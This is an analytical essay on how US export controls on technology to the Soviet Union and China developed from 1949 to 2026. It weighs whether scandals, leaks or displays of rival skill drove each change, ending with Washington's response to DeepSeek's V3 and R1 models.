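The Sputnik scare changed American schools, laboratories and space policy, but it had little effect on the rules for selling technology abroad. According to the book chapter *Export Controls*, the Export Control Act of 1949 governed policy "virtually unchanged" for two decades, so no new export control statute followed Sputnik in that period. To see whether later scares did more, we can go through the main changes up to 2024 in order and check what officials had already decided before each supposed trigger.

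### Controls older than the Soviet bomb

The United States first used export controls in wartime. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces them to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. They became a lasting peacetime policy after the Second World War. The first Soviet atomic test, on August 29, 1949, is the most obvious scare that could have prompted that change.

The first Soviet atomic test could not have prompted the Export Control Act, because Congress passed the act in February 1949, six months before the test. Washington had already resolved in December 1947 to use export controls against the Communist bloc. *Export Controls* places the act shortly after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the start of the Berlin blockade, both in 1948. Those events alarmed Americans about Soviet intentions but gave them no information about Soviet engineering. The act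 was also meant to address shortages. The findings that open the U.S. Congress' *Export Control Act of 1949* (1949) begin with materials in short supply at home and abroad.

The case is harder to judge for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to Communist countries. GlyphSignal's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* dates it from 1949 to March 1994. The allies agreed to form the committee late in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, but American officials had been asking Western Europe for matching controls since 1948, because an American embargo would achieve little if European factories filled the orders.

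News of the Soviet bomb caused little alarm at first among officials, the press or the public, as American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* recounts. Everyone had expected the Soviets to build one eventually, though experts had guessed around 1952. The test was still a strategic shock, because the early date meant that Soviet scientists were better than Americans had thought or that spies had helped them.

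### Propeller machines for Leningrad

The first clear case of a public outcry changing export policy came almost forty years later, over machines sold to the Soviet Union. In 1980 the Soviets wanted machines that could cut submarine propellers smooth enough to run quietly, which no CoCom member could legally supply. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with the Norwegian firm Kongsberg to disguise the machines as less advanced ones, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

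Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine shipped four computer-controlled machine tools to a submarine factory in Leningrad. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, moving along nine axes at once. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* adds that the Japanese trade ministry was told they were a simpler, permitted model for a civilian plant.

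Western governments discovered the sale only in 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, the Pentagon said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. In July, eight members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette recorder with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds. The Senate then voted to shut Toshiba out of the American market, which was worth $2.5 billion a year to the company.

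Until then, policy had been moving toward looser controls. In January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that export controls cost the economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year without making the country much safer, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). In April the House passed a bill with major reforms to relax them. Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls* says the reaction to the propeller machines nearly stopped that effort and helped delay the final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, until August 1988.

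The act did punish both companies, but the final sanctions were much weaker than the Senate's ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* reported that one of the most pervasive lobbying campaigns Washington had seen in years had by then worn down the anger. The presidential order imposing the sanctions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, begins with limits on government purchases. The same act also created a way to drop many restrictions that only the United States imposed. At a 1988 CoCom meeting, the allies likewise agreed to toughen enforcement and shorten the list of controlled goods. Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reports that officials hoped the tougher enforcement would persuade Congress to drop the sanctions.

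The scandal clearly caused the sanctions, since no one could have proposed punishing Toshiba without knowing about the sale. It also made allies stricter. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, tightened its export law and doubled its number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. But the scandal only slowed the general loosening of controls already under way. Congress mostly dealt with the two firms, although President Reagan had said in a September 1987 statement that the problem of diverted technology was broader than their violations (Reagan Library, 1987).

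### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The next scandal led to a lasting and costly change. In the 1990s, American companies launched some commercial satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but unreliable. In February 1996, a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after liftoff. Insurers wanted outsiders to examine the failure. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, took part in a review, and its report reached the Chinese launch company.

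A rocket that launches satellites shares much with a long-range missile, so advice on one can help with the other. An interagency team later studied what China had gained. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the team thought the review might have helped China find the cause of the failure sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. The team worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western specialists diagnose a failure, a skill they could apply to every missile program. Most of these findings describe possible effects of the advice rather than actual ones.

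The public first heard of it two years later. In April 1998, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes for possible export violations, and other news reports cited a classified Pentagon analysis that found harm to national security, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999). By October, Congress had passed a defense law that returned commercial satellites to the munitions list, the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment, which has much stricter licensing. The change took effect on March 15, 1999.

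Congress passed this law in response to news stories and hearings, before the House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox had finished investigating Chinese acquisition of American technology. People often credit the law to the committee, but its inquiry only added to the pressure. The committee approved its classified report on December 30, 1998, and released a public version in May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

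Congress could act so fast partly because the remedy already existed. President Clinton had moved control of commercial satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department only in 1996, a decision that a U.S. Senate hearing on the affair examined in 1998. Opponents of that move could ask Congress to reverse it. This fits the view that scares set the timing of prepared policies, though the scandal also gave opponents a new and relevant argument. The law still matched the harm only loosely, because the harm had come from engineers' advice about Chinese rockets, while the law made it harder to sell a satellite to anyone, including a broadcaster in an allied country.

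American manufacturers said the rule change badly hurt their business. By the industry's own figures, their share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to around two-fifths in the years after the change. European competitors began to advertise satellites without controlled American parts, which customers could buy without waiting for State Department approval. This is good evidence that the rule drove some buyers away.

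It is harder to say how many buyers the law drove away. The telecommunications boom ended at about the same time, and orders for new satellites fell sharply. European companies were also becoming better competitors regardless of American law. American companies' share of the market can also fall because their own government orders fewer satellites, which export rules don't affect. The industry's figures are therefore more an upper limit on the damage than a measurement of it. Congress eventually accepted that the law had gone too far. In January 2013 it allowed the president to return commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's control, and in 2014 the administration returned most of them while still barring exports to China.

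### Punishing companies, then repairing the punishment

The first large controls on Chinese technology companies also began with broken rules. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from its American suppliers in April 2018 because it had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran in violation of US sanctions. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) says the government's original stated reason for putting Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 was that the company had sold to Iran, lied to American officials and destroyed evidence. Officials also worried about Huawei's role in 5G networks, so the listing was partly a reaction to Chinese technical success, but the violations gave them a legal reason to act.

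Even after the listing, American companies kept selling Huawei chips that they made outside the United States, and Huawei designed replacements that factories in Taiwan produced with American tools. In May 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the listing had not achieved its goals, and it extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei then stockpiled chips that other companies had designed, which the new rule did not cover, so the department restricted those too in August.

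Neither step required a new Chinese achievement. Officials saw that a control had failed and wrote a wider one. This is a fourth explanation of policy, alongside warning, exaggeration and timing, and it recurs. Companies find gaps in a rule, and officials close them with the next one. Officials may therefore appear to be reacting to the latest headline when they are fixing problems with earlier rules.

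### The long preparation of the October 2022 rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS moved from targeting individual Chinese companies to restricting sales to the whole country. Its rule covered the best AI chips and the machines, software and American expertise that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. The rule astonished analysts, although almost every part of it had a traceable history.

The Chinese government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 since at least 2017, when it published a plan to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites that ambition among its reasons for the controls. The plan was not proof of technical progress, but its 2030 target worried people in Washington.

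A defense law enacted in August 2018 included the Export Control Reform Act, which provided the legal authority for the 2022 rule. It also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise Congress, and in 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China. At the same time, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were publishing proposals to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. China could not make these machines itself, and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for about 90 percent of the supply.

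Three people who had written the proposals then took jobs in Joe Biden's White House: Jason Matheny, who had run CSET; Tarun Chhabra, a researcher there; and Chris McGuire, the commission's director of research. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the incoming team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Kingdon describes advocates who wait near government for their chance, but these three now worked inside it.

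Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026) reports that a committee of cabinet-level officials approved the approach in the summer of 2021 and that a first plan was ready by the end of that year. The two accounts agree on the preparation, but The Wire China reports that Biden signed off by early 2022, while Carnegie describes high-level debate and company lobbying that delayed a final decision. Both could be true if Biden approved the policy and his officials kept arguing about details.

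The agencies disagreed over the substance of the policy. The Treasury wanted to keep China dependent on American technology, because this gave Washington leverage and because the Treasury expected China to catch up anyway. The National Security Council (NSC), the Pentagon, and the State and Energy departments wanted to cut China off. They thought AI ability would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later.

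On September 16, 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said publicly that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." The reason, according to Carnegie, was that an AI developer can link many older chips together to match fewer new ones, so a fixed lead of two generations would no longer keep China from training powerful models. The speech mostly announced a decision already made, since the government had privately told Nvidia three weeks earlier that it now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

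### Why October?

If the plan was ready at the end of 2021, China's reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan may help explain why the government finally acted. After she visited on August 2, 2022, China sent warships and nearly two hundred aircraft and fired missiles into the waters around the island. Both accounts emphasize this episode. One official told Carnegie that it "enabled us to pull the trigger." Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the exercises clarified the need to act quickly.

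This is a good example of a policy window. China's actions that week made a confrontation with Washington look unavoidable, which weakened the argument that new controls would spoil relations. The window had nothing to do with technical progress, as China revealed no new capability that week.

The other deadline was the start of full production of Nvidia's H100. Officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese buyers could get the chip. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, also thought the new chips were a key factor in the timing. They noted that White House officials had been discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration without reaching an agreement. The administration went ahead alone, partly to show those allies that it would accept losses too.

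The H100 deadline explains the timing of the China rule without a Chinese breakthrough. Even without the Taiwan crisis, the rule would probably have arrived within months, because every month of delay would have put more H100s in Chinese data centers. Much of this history comes from officials who would like to be remembered as strategists, but the commission's report was public in 2021. The Wire China also reports that at a Christmas party that year, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why Washington wouldn't use on Russia the measure it was planning to use on China. Washington used it on Russia in February 2022, eight months before the China rule.

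BIS nonetheless skipped the usual public comment period on the chipmaking controls, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The need may have been real, but it had not taken the government by surprise.

### A missile test and a mining chip

Two displays of Chinese skill occurred while officials were preparing the rule. The more dramatic was a hypersonic weapon, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver to avoid defenses. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested one that could carry a nuclear warhead, and that the test surprised American intelligence. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, said he didn't know if it was quite a Sputnik moment but thought it was "very close to that," according to Axios' *Top general* (2021). *Gen. Milley calls Chinese weapon test 'very concerning'* (Burns, 2021) reported that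 China said it had been testing a reusable spacecraft.

A week later Milley said the comparison with Sputnik didn't quite hold, because Sputnik had shown an entirely new capability, whereas the United States had been working on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). This qualification drew less attention than the original remark.

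The test may have contributed to the rule. The Pentagon was already worried that Chinese forces were catching up, and the rule mentions hypersonic weapons among the things Chinese engineers design with advanced computers. But officials had approved their approach before the news broke. Half a year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) had restricted seven Chinese supercomputing organizations over their support for the military, and BIS had listed four others in 2015. The reports gave officials a vivid example of a danger they had been acting on for years. Pentagon memos from the autumn of 2021 could show whether the test also persuaded any doubters, which would mean it had more influence on the rule.

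The other display was a chip from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. Chipmakers name each process generation by a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means more circuits in the same space. SMIC was selling chips from a 7-nanometer process by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier, according to CSIS. They were simple chips for mining cryptocurrency, but they were embarrassing for Washington, which had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 to keep it from going below about 10 nanometers.

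That listing was badly worded. It told officials to refuse by default only equipment "uniquely required" for the most advanced chips, but factories use most of the same machines for older chips, so hardly any equipment qualified. Companies pointed this out in their license applications, and Commerce approved many of them. Industry sources told CSIS that Commerce began refusing nearly all licenses for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021. So the tightening probably started before the mining chip became widely known, although officials may have heard about the chip sooner than the public.

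SMIC's chip could have influenced the equipment half of the October rule, which tried to push Chinese factories back to older processes, but not the half about Nvidia. Comparing the equipment thresholds in the late 2021 plan with those in the final rule would settle the question. If they matched, SMIC's success did not change them.

### Huawei's phone and the October 2023 update

The best-known display of Chinese chipmaking came on August 29, 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. According to Asia Times, the research firm TechInsights took one apart and announced on September 3 that SMIC had made the processor. It was another 7-nanometer chip, but far harder to make than one for mining cryptocurrency. Chinese state media called it proof that the American controls had failed.

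On October 17 BIS published stricter rules. The update was under way well before the phone, although the order of events suggests a reaction. Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported on June 28 that Commerce had a proposal, due in July, aimed partly at Nvidia's A800. Biden's officials had decided from the start to revise the controls about once a year. *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (Freifeld and Alper, 2023) reported that officials had told Beijing to expect the update around the controls' first anniversary, which would explain the date.

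The new rules mostly addressed AI chips that China might buy, whereas the phone had raised the separate problem of chips that China could make. To catch the A800 and H800, BIS began judging chips by their total performance and by performance relative to size. It required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, to stop them from buying through foreign branches. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) note that the package also exempted some chips for consumer products and put 13 Chinese organizations involved in designing advanced computing chips on the Entity List.

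The update's longer list of restricted chipmaking machines could have been a response to the phone, but sources had told Freifeld and Alper that the additions were meant to match new Dutch and Japanese rules, which those governments had agreed to in principle in January. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* judged that the whole update reflected the original intention of the 2022 rules.

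The Mate 60 Pro may still have strengthened a few people's resolve. For months, Commerce had favored letting Nvidia sell something roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other departments overruled it. The Wire China doesn't report when. The phone could have decided the matter if this happened in September, but it was irrelevant if it happened in June, when the proposal already targeted the A800. June seems more likely, but that is a guess, and a dated draft would be better evidence.

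Officials also disagreed about how alarming the phone was. Raimondo said in September that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, but by December she was promising the "strongest action possible." *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue* (Xie, 2023) adds that a House committee thought the chip had almost certainly required American technology and should count as an export violation.

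### Leaks and feats

Policymakers had a practical reason to respond to leaks with export controls. A leak involves a seller, a buyer and a gap in the rules, so officials know whom to punish and what to forbid. When a rival develops a technology at home, there may be no sale to stop, and export controls can apply only if somebody shows that foreign tools or parts went into it.

The record before 2025 fits that reasoning. Toshiba's machines, the satellite reviews, and ZTE's and Huawei's dealings with Iran all led to sanctions or stricter controls. So did the news in October 2024 that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, might unknowingly have made chips for Huawei. BIS then published a rule requiring more scrutiny of chip factories. None of the other scares (the Soviet bomb, Sputnik, the hypersonic test, SMIC's mining chip and the Mate 60 Pro) clearly caused a new export control.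 At most, they strengthened the case for measures officials had already begun.

Ten episodes is a small sample, and the comparison overstates how often leaks change policy. We remember Toshiba because members of Congress smashed its products with sledgehammers, while most illegal exports end in a fine that few people hear about. A fairer test would count how many of the serious diversions prosecuted by Commerce and the Justice Department changed a rule. The share would surely be much lower than five out of five. Leaks seem to change policy when they become public scandals, and even then lobbying can weaken the result, as it did for Toshiba, or a later Congress can undo it, as happened with satellites.

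The October 2022 rule, the most important control of the period, belongs to neither group. Officials wrote it because of a forecast about what computing power would make possible, and they timed it with Taiwan and Nvidia's production schedule in mind. In 2021, the AI commission's report was a better guide to what was coming than the news about Chinese missiles.

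## What Washington did after DeepSeek's model of January 2025

Before 2025, public scandals about leaked technology were more likely than displays of a rival's skill to change export controls. DeepSeek's release was mainly a display of skill, so by that pattern it should have had little effect on the chip rules. But it caused far more alarm than Huawei's phone had, and people also suspected a leak because nobody outside DeepSeek knew exactly which American chips it owned.

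### Two models, a month apart

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in late December 2024. On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, it released R1, which it built by training V3 further in reasoning.

V3's designers saved computing power in several ways. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the fragment of a word that language models read and write. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek also compressed the running record that a model keeps of the text so far, which takes up much of a chip's memory. In its previous model, V2, that technique cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount, according to a Chinese article translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two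 newer savings. Engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than usual but faster to process, and they timed the traffic between chips to overlap with the calculations.

To train R1, DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and collected 16 attempts at each. Training then made the better attempts more likely, without anyone having to write worked solutions. The weight of each attempt is its score minus the average score of the 16, divided by the scores' standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version trained this way alone improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a hard American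 mathematics competition for school students. That version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and more training to produce R1.

OpenAI already had a reasoning model. R1 was new in that its developer, DeepSeek, was Chinese, published the weights and explained the method. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called DeepSeek's V3 model the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's model hid.

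DeepSeek's V3 report, with its famous cost figure, had come out in December without moving markets. The investors who sold on January 27 were therefore reacting largely to information that had been public for a month.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The figure comes from a calculation in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. With 2,048 chips running at once, the main run lasted about 54 days.

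DeepSeek's reported GPU hours for training are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The estimate shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but outsiders can check only the model's size and have to trust the company about the amount of text.

DeepSeek disclosed that the $5.6 million total excludes earlier experiments. It also doesn't cover R1's extra training, and the $2 an hour is an assumed rental rate that doesn't reflect the chips' purchase price. Amodei repeated reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. At that price, roughly $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. The 50,000 figure goes back to what ChinaTalk described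 as an analyst's best guess, and DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100 chips.

The $5.6 million covered a single training run, but many people took it to be the price of DeepSeek's whole effort and compared it with the billions that American companies spend on AI. The fair comparison is with the cost of another training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek's model. Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars and thought Sonnet was still clearly better than DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's saving on a single run was therefore roughly five- to tenfold, which is impressive but far less than the thousandfold saving suggested by the comparison with billions.

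Amodei argued that even this was normal. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. If V3 was also as much weaker than the American models of a year earlier as they would have been with half the computing power, it should have cost about one-eighth as much to train. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) supports the fourfold rate. It estimates that better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, which multiply to about four.

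The least certain step in Amodei's calculation is the factor of two he allows for V3 being a weaker model, and he had reasons to play down a competitor. Compared with Llama 3.1, which was only five months older, V3 was well ahead of the trend. But Llama was easy to beat on cost because Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token. Overall, V3 looks like a very good example of a familiar kind of progress. People who follow AI closely had reason to raise their opinion of DeepSeek in December, but little reason to change their other views in late January.

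### A falling market and a "wake-up call"

Nvidia's record loss was part of a wider fall in American stocks, which Meyer (2025) put at over $1 trillion in total. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, another chip designer, fell over 19 percent and TSMC's American shares fell more than 15 percent. Meyer thought the new administration had been as surprised as the investors.

President Trump spoke to House Republicans in Florida the same day. According to The Hill, he called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" but also said it could be very positive, since companies might get the same result for less money. He added that nobody really knew whether the low cost was true, according to a longer quotation in The Daily Wire. He also praised his decision a week earlier to revoke Joe Biden's AI regulations so that companies could concentrate on being the best.

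Trump's response was unusually relaxed for a president during a technology scare. Eisenhower had also tried to calm people in 1957, but he didn't welcome Sputnik as a way to save money, as Trump did with DeepSeek's model. Trump wanted companies to compete harder, and he had already taken the step he linked to that goal.

### Two opposite lessons about chips

Within ten days, writers on export controls had drawn contradictory conclusions from DeepSeek's success. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. It reasoned that American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers have to find better methods. If China later makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. The paper also pointed to two older weaknesses in the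 controls: a black market in controlled chips and remote access to chips in other countries.

The best evidence for this argument is in V3's engineering. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with American rules, and DeepSeek worked hard to manage the traffic between them. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in a July 2024 interview that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. But in the same interview he traced the memory-saving technique to a young researcher who wanted to design an alternative to the standard method. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result, with half the gap coming from model design and training and half from their use of data. A company that far behind has a reason to work on efficiency even without export controls.

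People who thought the controls were working could cite a better quotation from Liang. When asked about raising money, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He said this half a year before the scare, when he had no obvious reason to influence the American debate. But as a businessman he wanted to buy more chips, and his remark doesn't show how much the bans slowed him down.

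RAND argued that DeepSeek had mostly used gaps in the rules. It had bought its 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which matched the restricted H100 in computing speed. Commerce officials realized that leaving the H800 unrestricted was a mistake a month after the October 2022 rule, but they took until October 2023 to correct it. After that, the best Nvidia chip that DeepSeek could legally buy was the H20, which RAND put at 6.7 times slower than the H100 in raw computing. On 2,048 H20s, V3's main training run would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. With nearly 14,000 H20s, DeepSeek could still have finished in 54 days, so the corrected rule would have made training V3 slower or more expensive but would not have prevented it.

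Amodei also argued that it is possible to hide $1 billion worth of smuggled or stockpiled chips, but hard to hide $10 billion worth and harder still to hide $100 billion worth. He expected the most powerful future models to need millions of chips, and he thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. On this view, the controls could never have stopped DeepSeek from succeeding with tens of thousands of chips.

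Both sides were too confident. The controls had hardly restricted DeepSeek when it bought the chips for V3, so its success can't show that strict controls fail, and it is poor evidence that scarcity made its engineers inventive. Under RAND's position, no result could count against the controls, because a Chinese success would prove that they have gaps and a Chinese failure would prove that they work. Amodei did better by making a prediction that people could later check, that the difference between American and Chinese chip supplies would grow with the next generation.

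DeepSeek changed few minds about policy. Amodei had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before the scare, and afterward he considered them even more important. Brookings already considered the controls leaky, and afterward it called for a lighter approach and more domestic investment.

### January to April 2025

The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on January 13, a week before R1. It required licenses to send advanced chips to most of the world but exempted close allies. It also set a limit for each of the remaining countries, beyond which BIS would refuse applications. Approved companies from the United States and allied countries could build data centers abroad without a license for each one if they kept at least 75 percent of their advanced chips within that group of countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside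 it.

National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and close allies, and would counter evasion of earlier controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention any Chinese model when it announced the rule. DeepSeek's V3 had been out for less than three weeks, which was hardly enough time for officials to write such a rule. The end of Biden's term on January 20 is a more obvious explanation for the timing.

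The rule also suggests the scale officials had in mind, since its controls on model weights applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴, about 3 percent of that threshold.

Congress and the states responded to DeepSeek directly. On January 29 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state devices on January 31, and a week later two members of the House proposed the same for federal devices. Their stated reason was that the app could pass Americans' data to the Chinese government. That is a fair concern about any Chinese app, but it is unrelated to how cheaply DeepSeek trained its model. Congress had already banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022. It had passed neither Hawley's bill nor the House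 bill by the time the administration began to loosen chip controls.

In March, BIS added about 80 organizations to the Entity List through two rules issued on the same day. More than 50 of the organizations were Chinese, including 42 in one rule. The bureau's reasons included China's military use of advanced computing, but DeepSeek was not on the list.

The only important chip decision that DeepSeek may have influenced concerned Nvidia's H20. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. Officials explained the requirement by saying that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern that went back to the October 2022 rule, and they didn't name DeepSeek.

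But R1 had made the H20 look more important. Reasoning models like R1 improve when they use more computing on each answer, and the H20, though slow for training, has the fast memory useful for running models. RAND and Amodei had both asked for restrictions on it soon after the market fall. If internal papers showed that officials adopted this argument in February or March, the H20 decision would be a clear case of a scare leading to a new control. Without such papers, the trade war is an equally good explanation. Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods that same week, and Beijing had just begun to require licenses for exports of several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic devices.

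A House committee on China published a report on DeepSeek on April 16. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models through distillation, and using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted. The report is the fullest official statement of the alarm over DeepSeek, but it came a week after the government's notice to Nvidia, so it can't have prompted that notice, though the committee could have pressed officials in private beforehand.

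### May 2025 to January 2026

From May, the main decisions loosened controls. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce it. Officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, promoting deals that included AI chips. Officials didn't cite DeepSeek, although the rule was the government's main measure against Chinese companies using American chips in other countries, a danger that DeepSeek had made people worry about. BIS promised a replacement but had still not published one in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, and the lack of one may have let chips reach Chinese companies outside China.

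In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change in a television interview, saying that the sales were part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese magnets, and that the United States should sell China enough of its less advanced chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

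Nvidia cited DeepSeek as a reason to allow sales of the H20, although RAND had used the release of DeepSeek's model to argue for restricting the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May that DeepSeek's models were among the best open ones in the world, and that the United States gained when such models ran best on American chips.

The larger change came on December 8, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, since the government would take 25 percent. He continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newest chips there. The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. It has over six times the computing speed of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy in January 2025, at the height of the alarm.

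The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by moving license applications for such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Its stated reason was to preserve "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and its explanation did not mention DeepSeek or any other Chinese model. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. They also had to list any remote users from China and six other countries, and the buyer had to screen its own customers.

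Under the rule, a Chinese company may get an H200 shipped from the United States to a data center in China, but the presumption of denial remains if the same company wants the chip in Malaysia. The policy also still presumes denial for chips that go to China from a third country. One practical explanation is that an American laboratory has to test samples of every batch in the United States, so officials can see what leaves the country and the government can collect its share.

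### The listing that never appeared

By 2025 officials had also decided that DeepSeek belonged on the Entity List, but the company was not added. Reuters reported on June 16, 2026, that the interagency committee in charge of the list had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. At least 75 of the Chinese organizations in those unpublished decisions worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Officials had selected dozens of other companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and others for supplying Russian drones that Poland had recovered.

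The case against DeepSeek was about its conduct. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that the company supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. In 2026 Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models. Officials presumably looked at DeepSeek so closely because of R1's success, but nobody gave the model's quality as a reason to list the company.

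BIS did not explain the delay. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The government had not added anyone to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, a positive signal for US-China relations.

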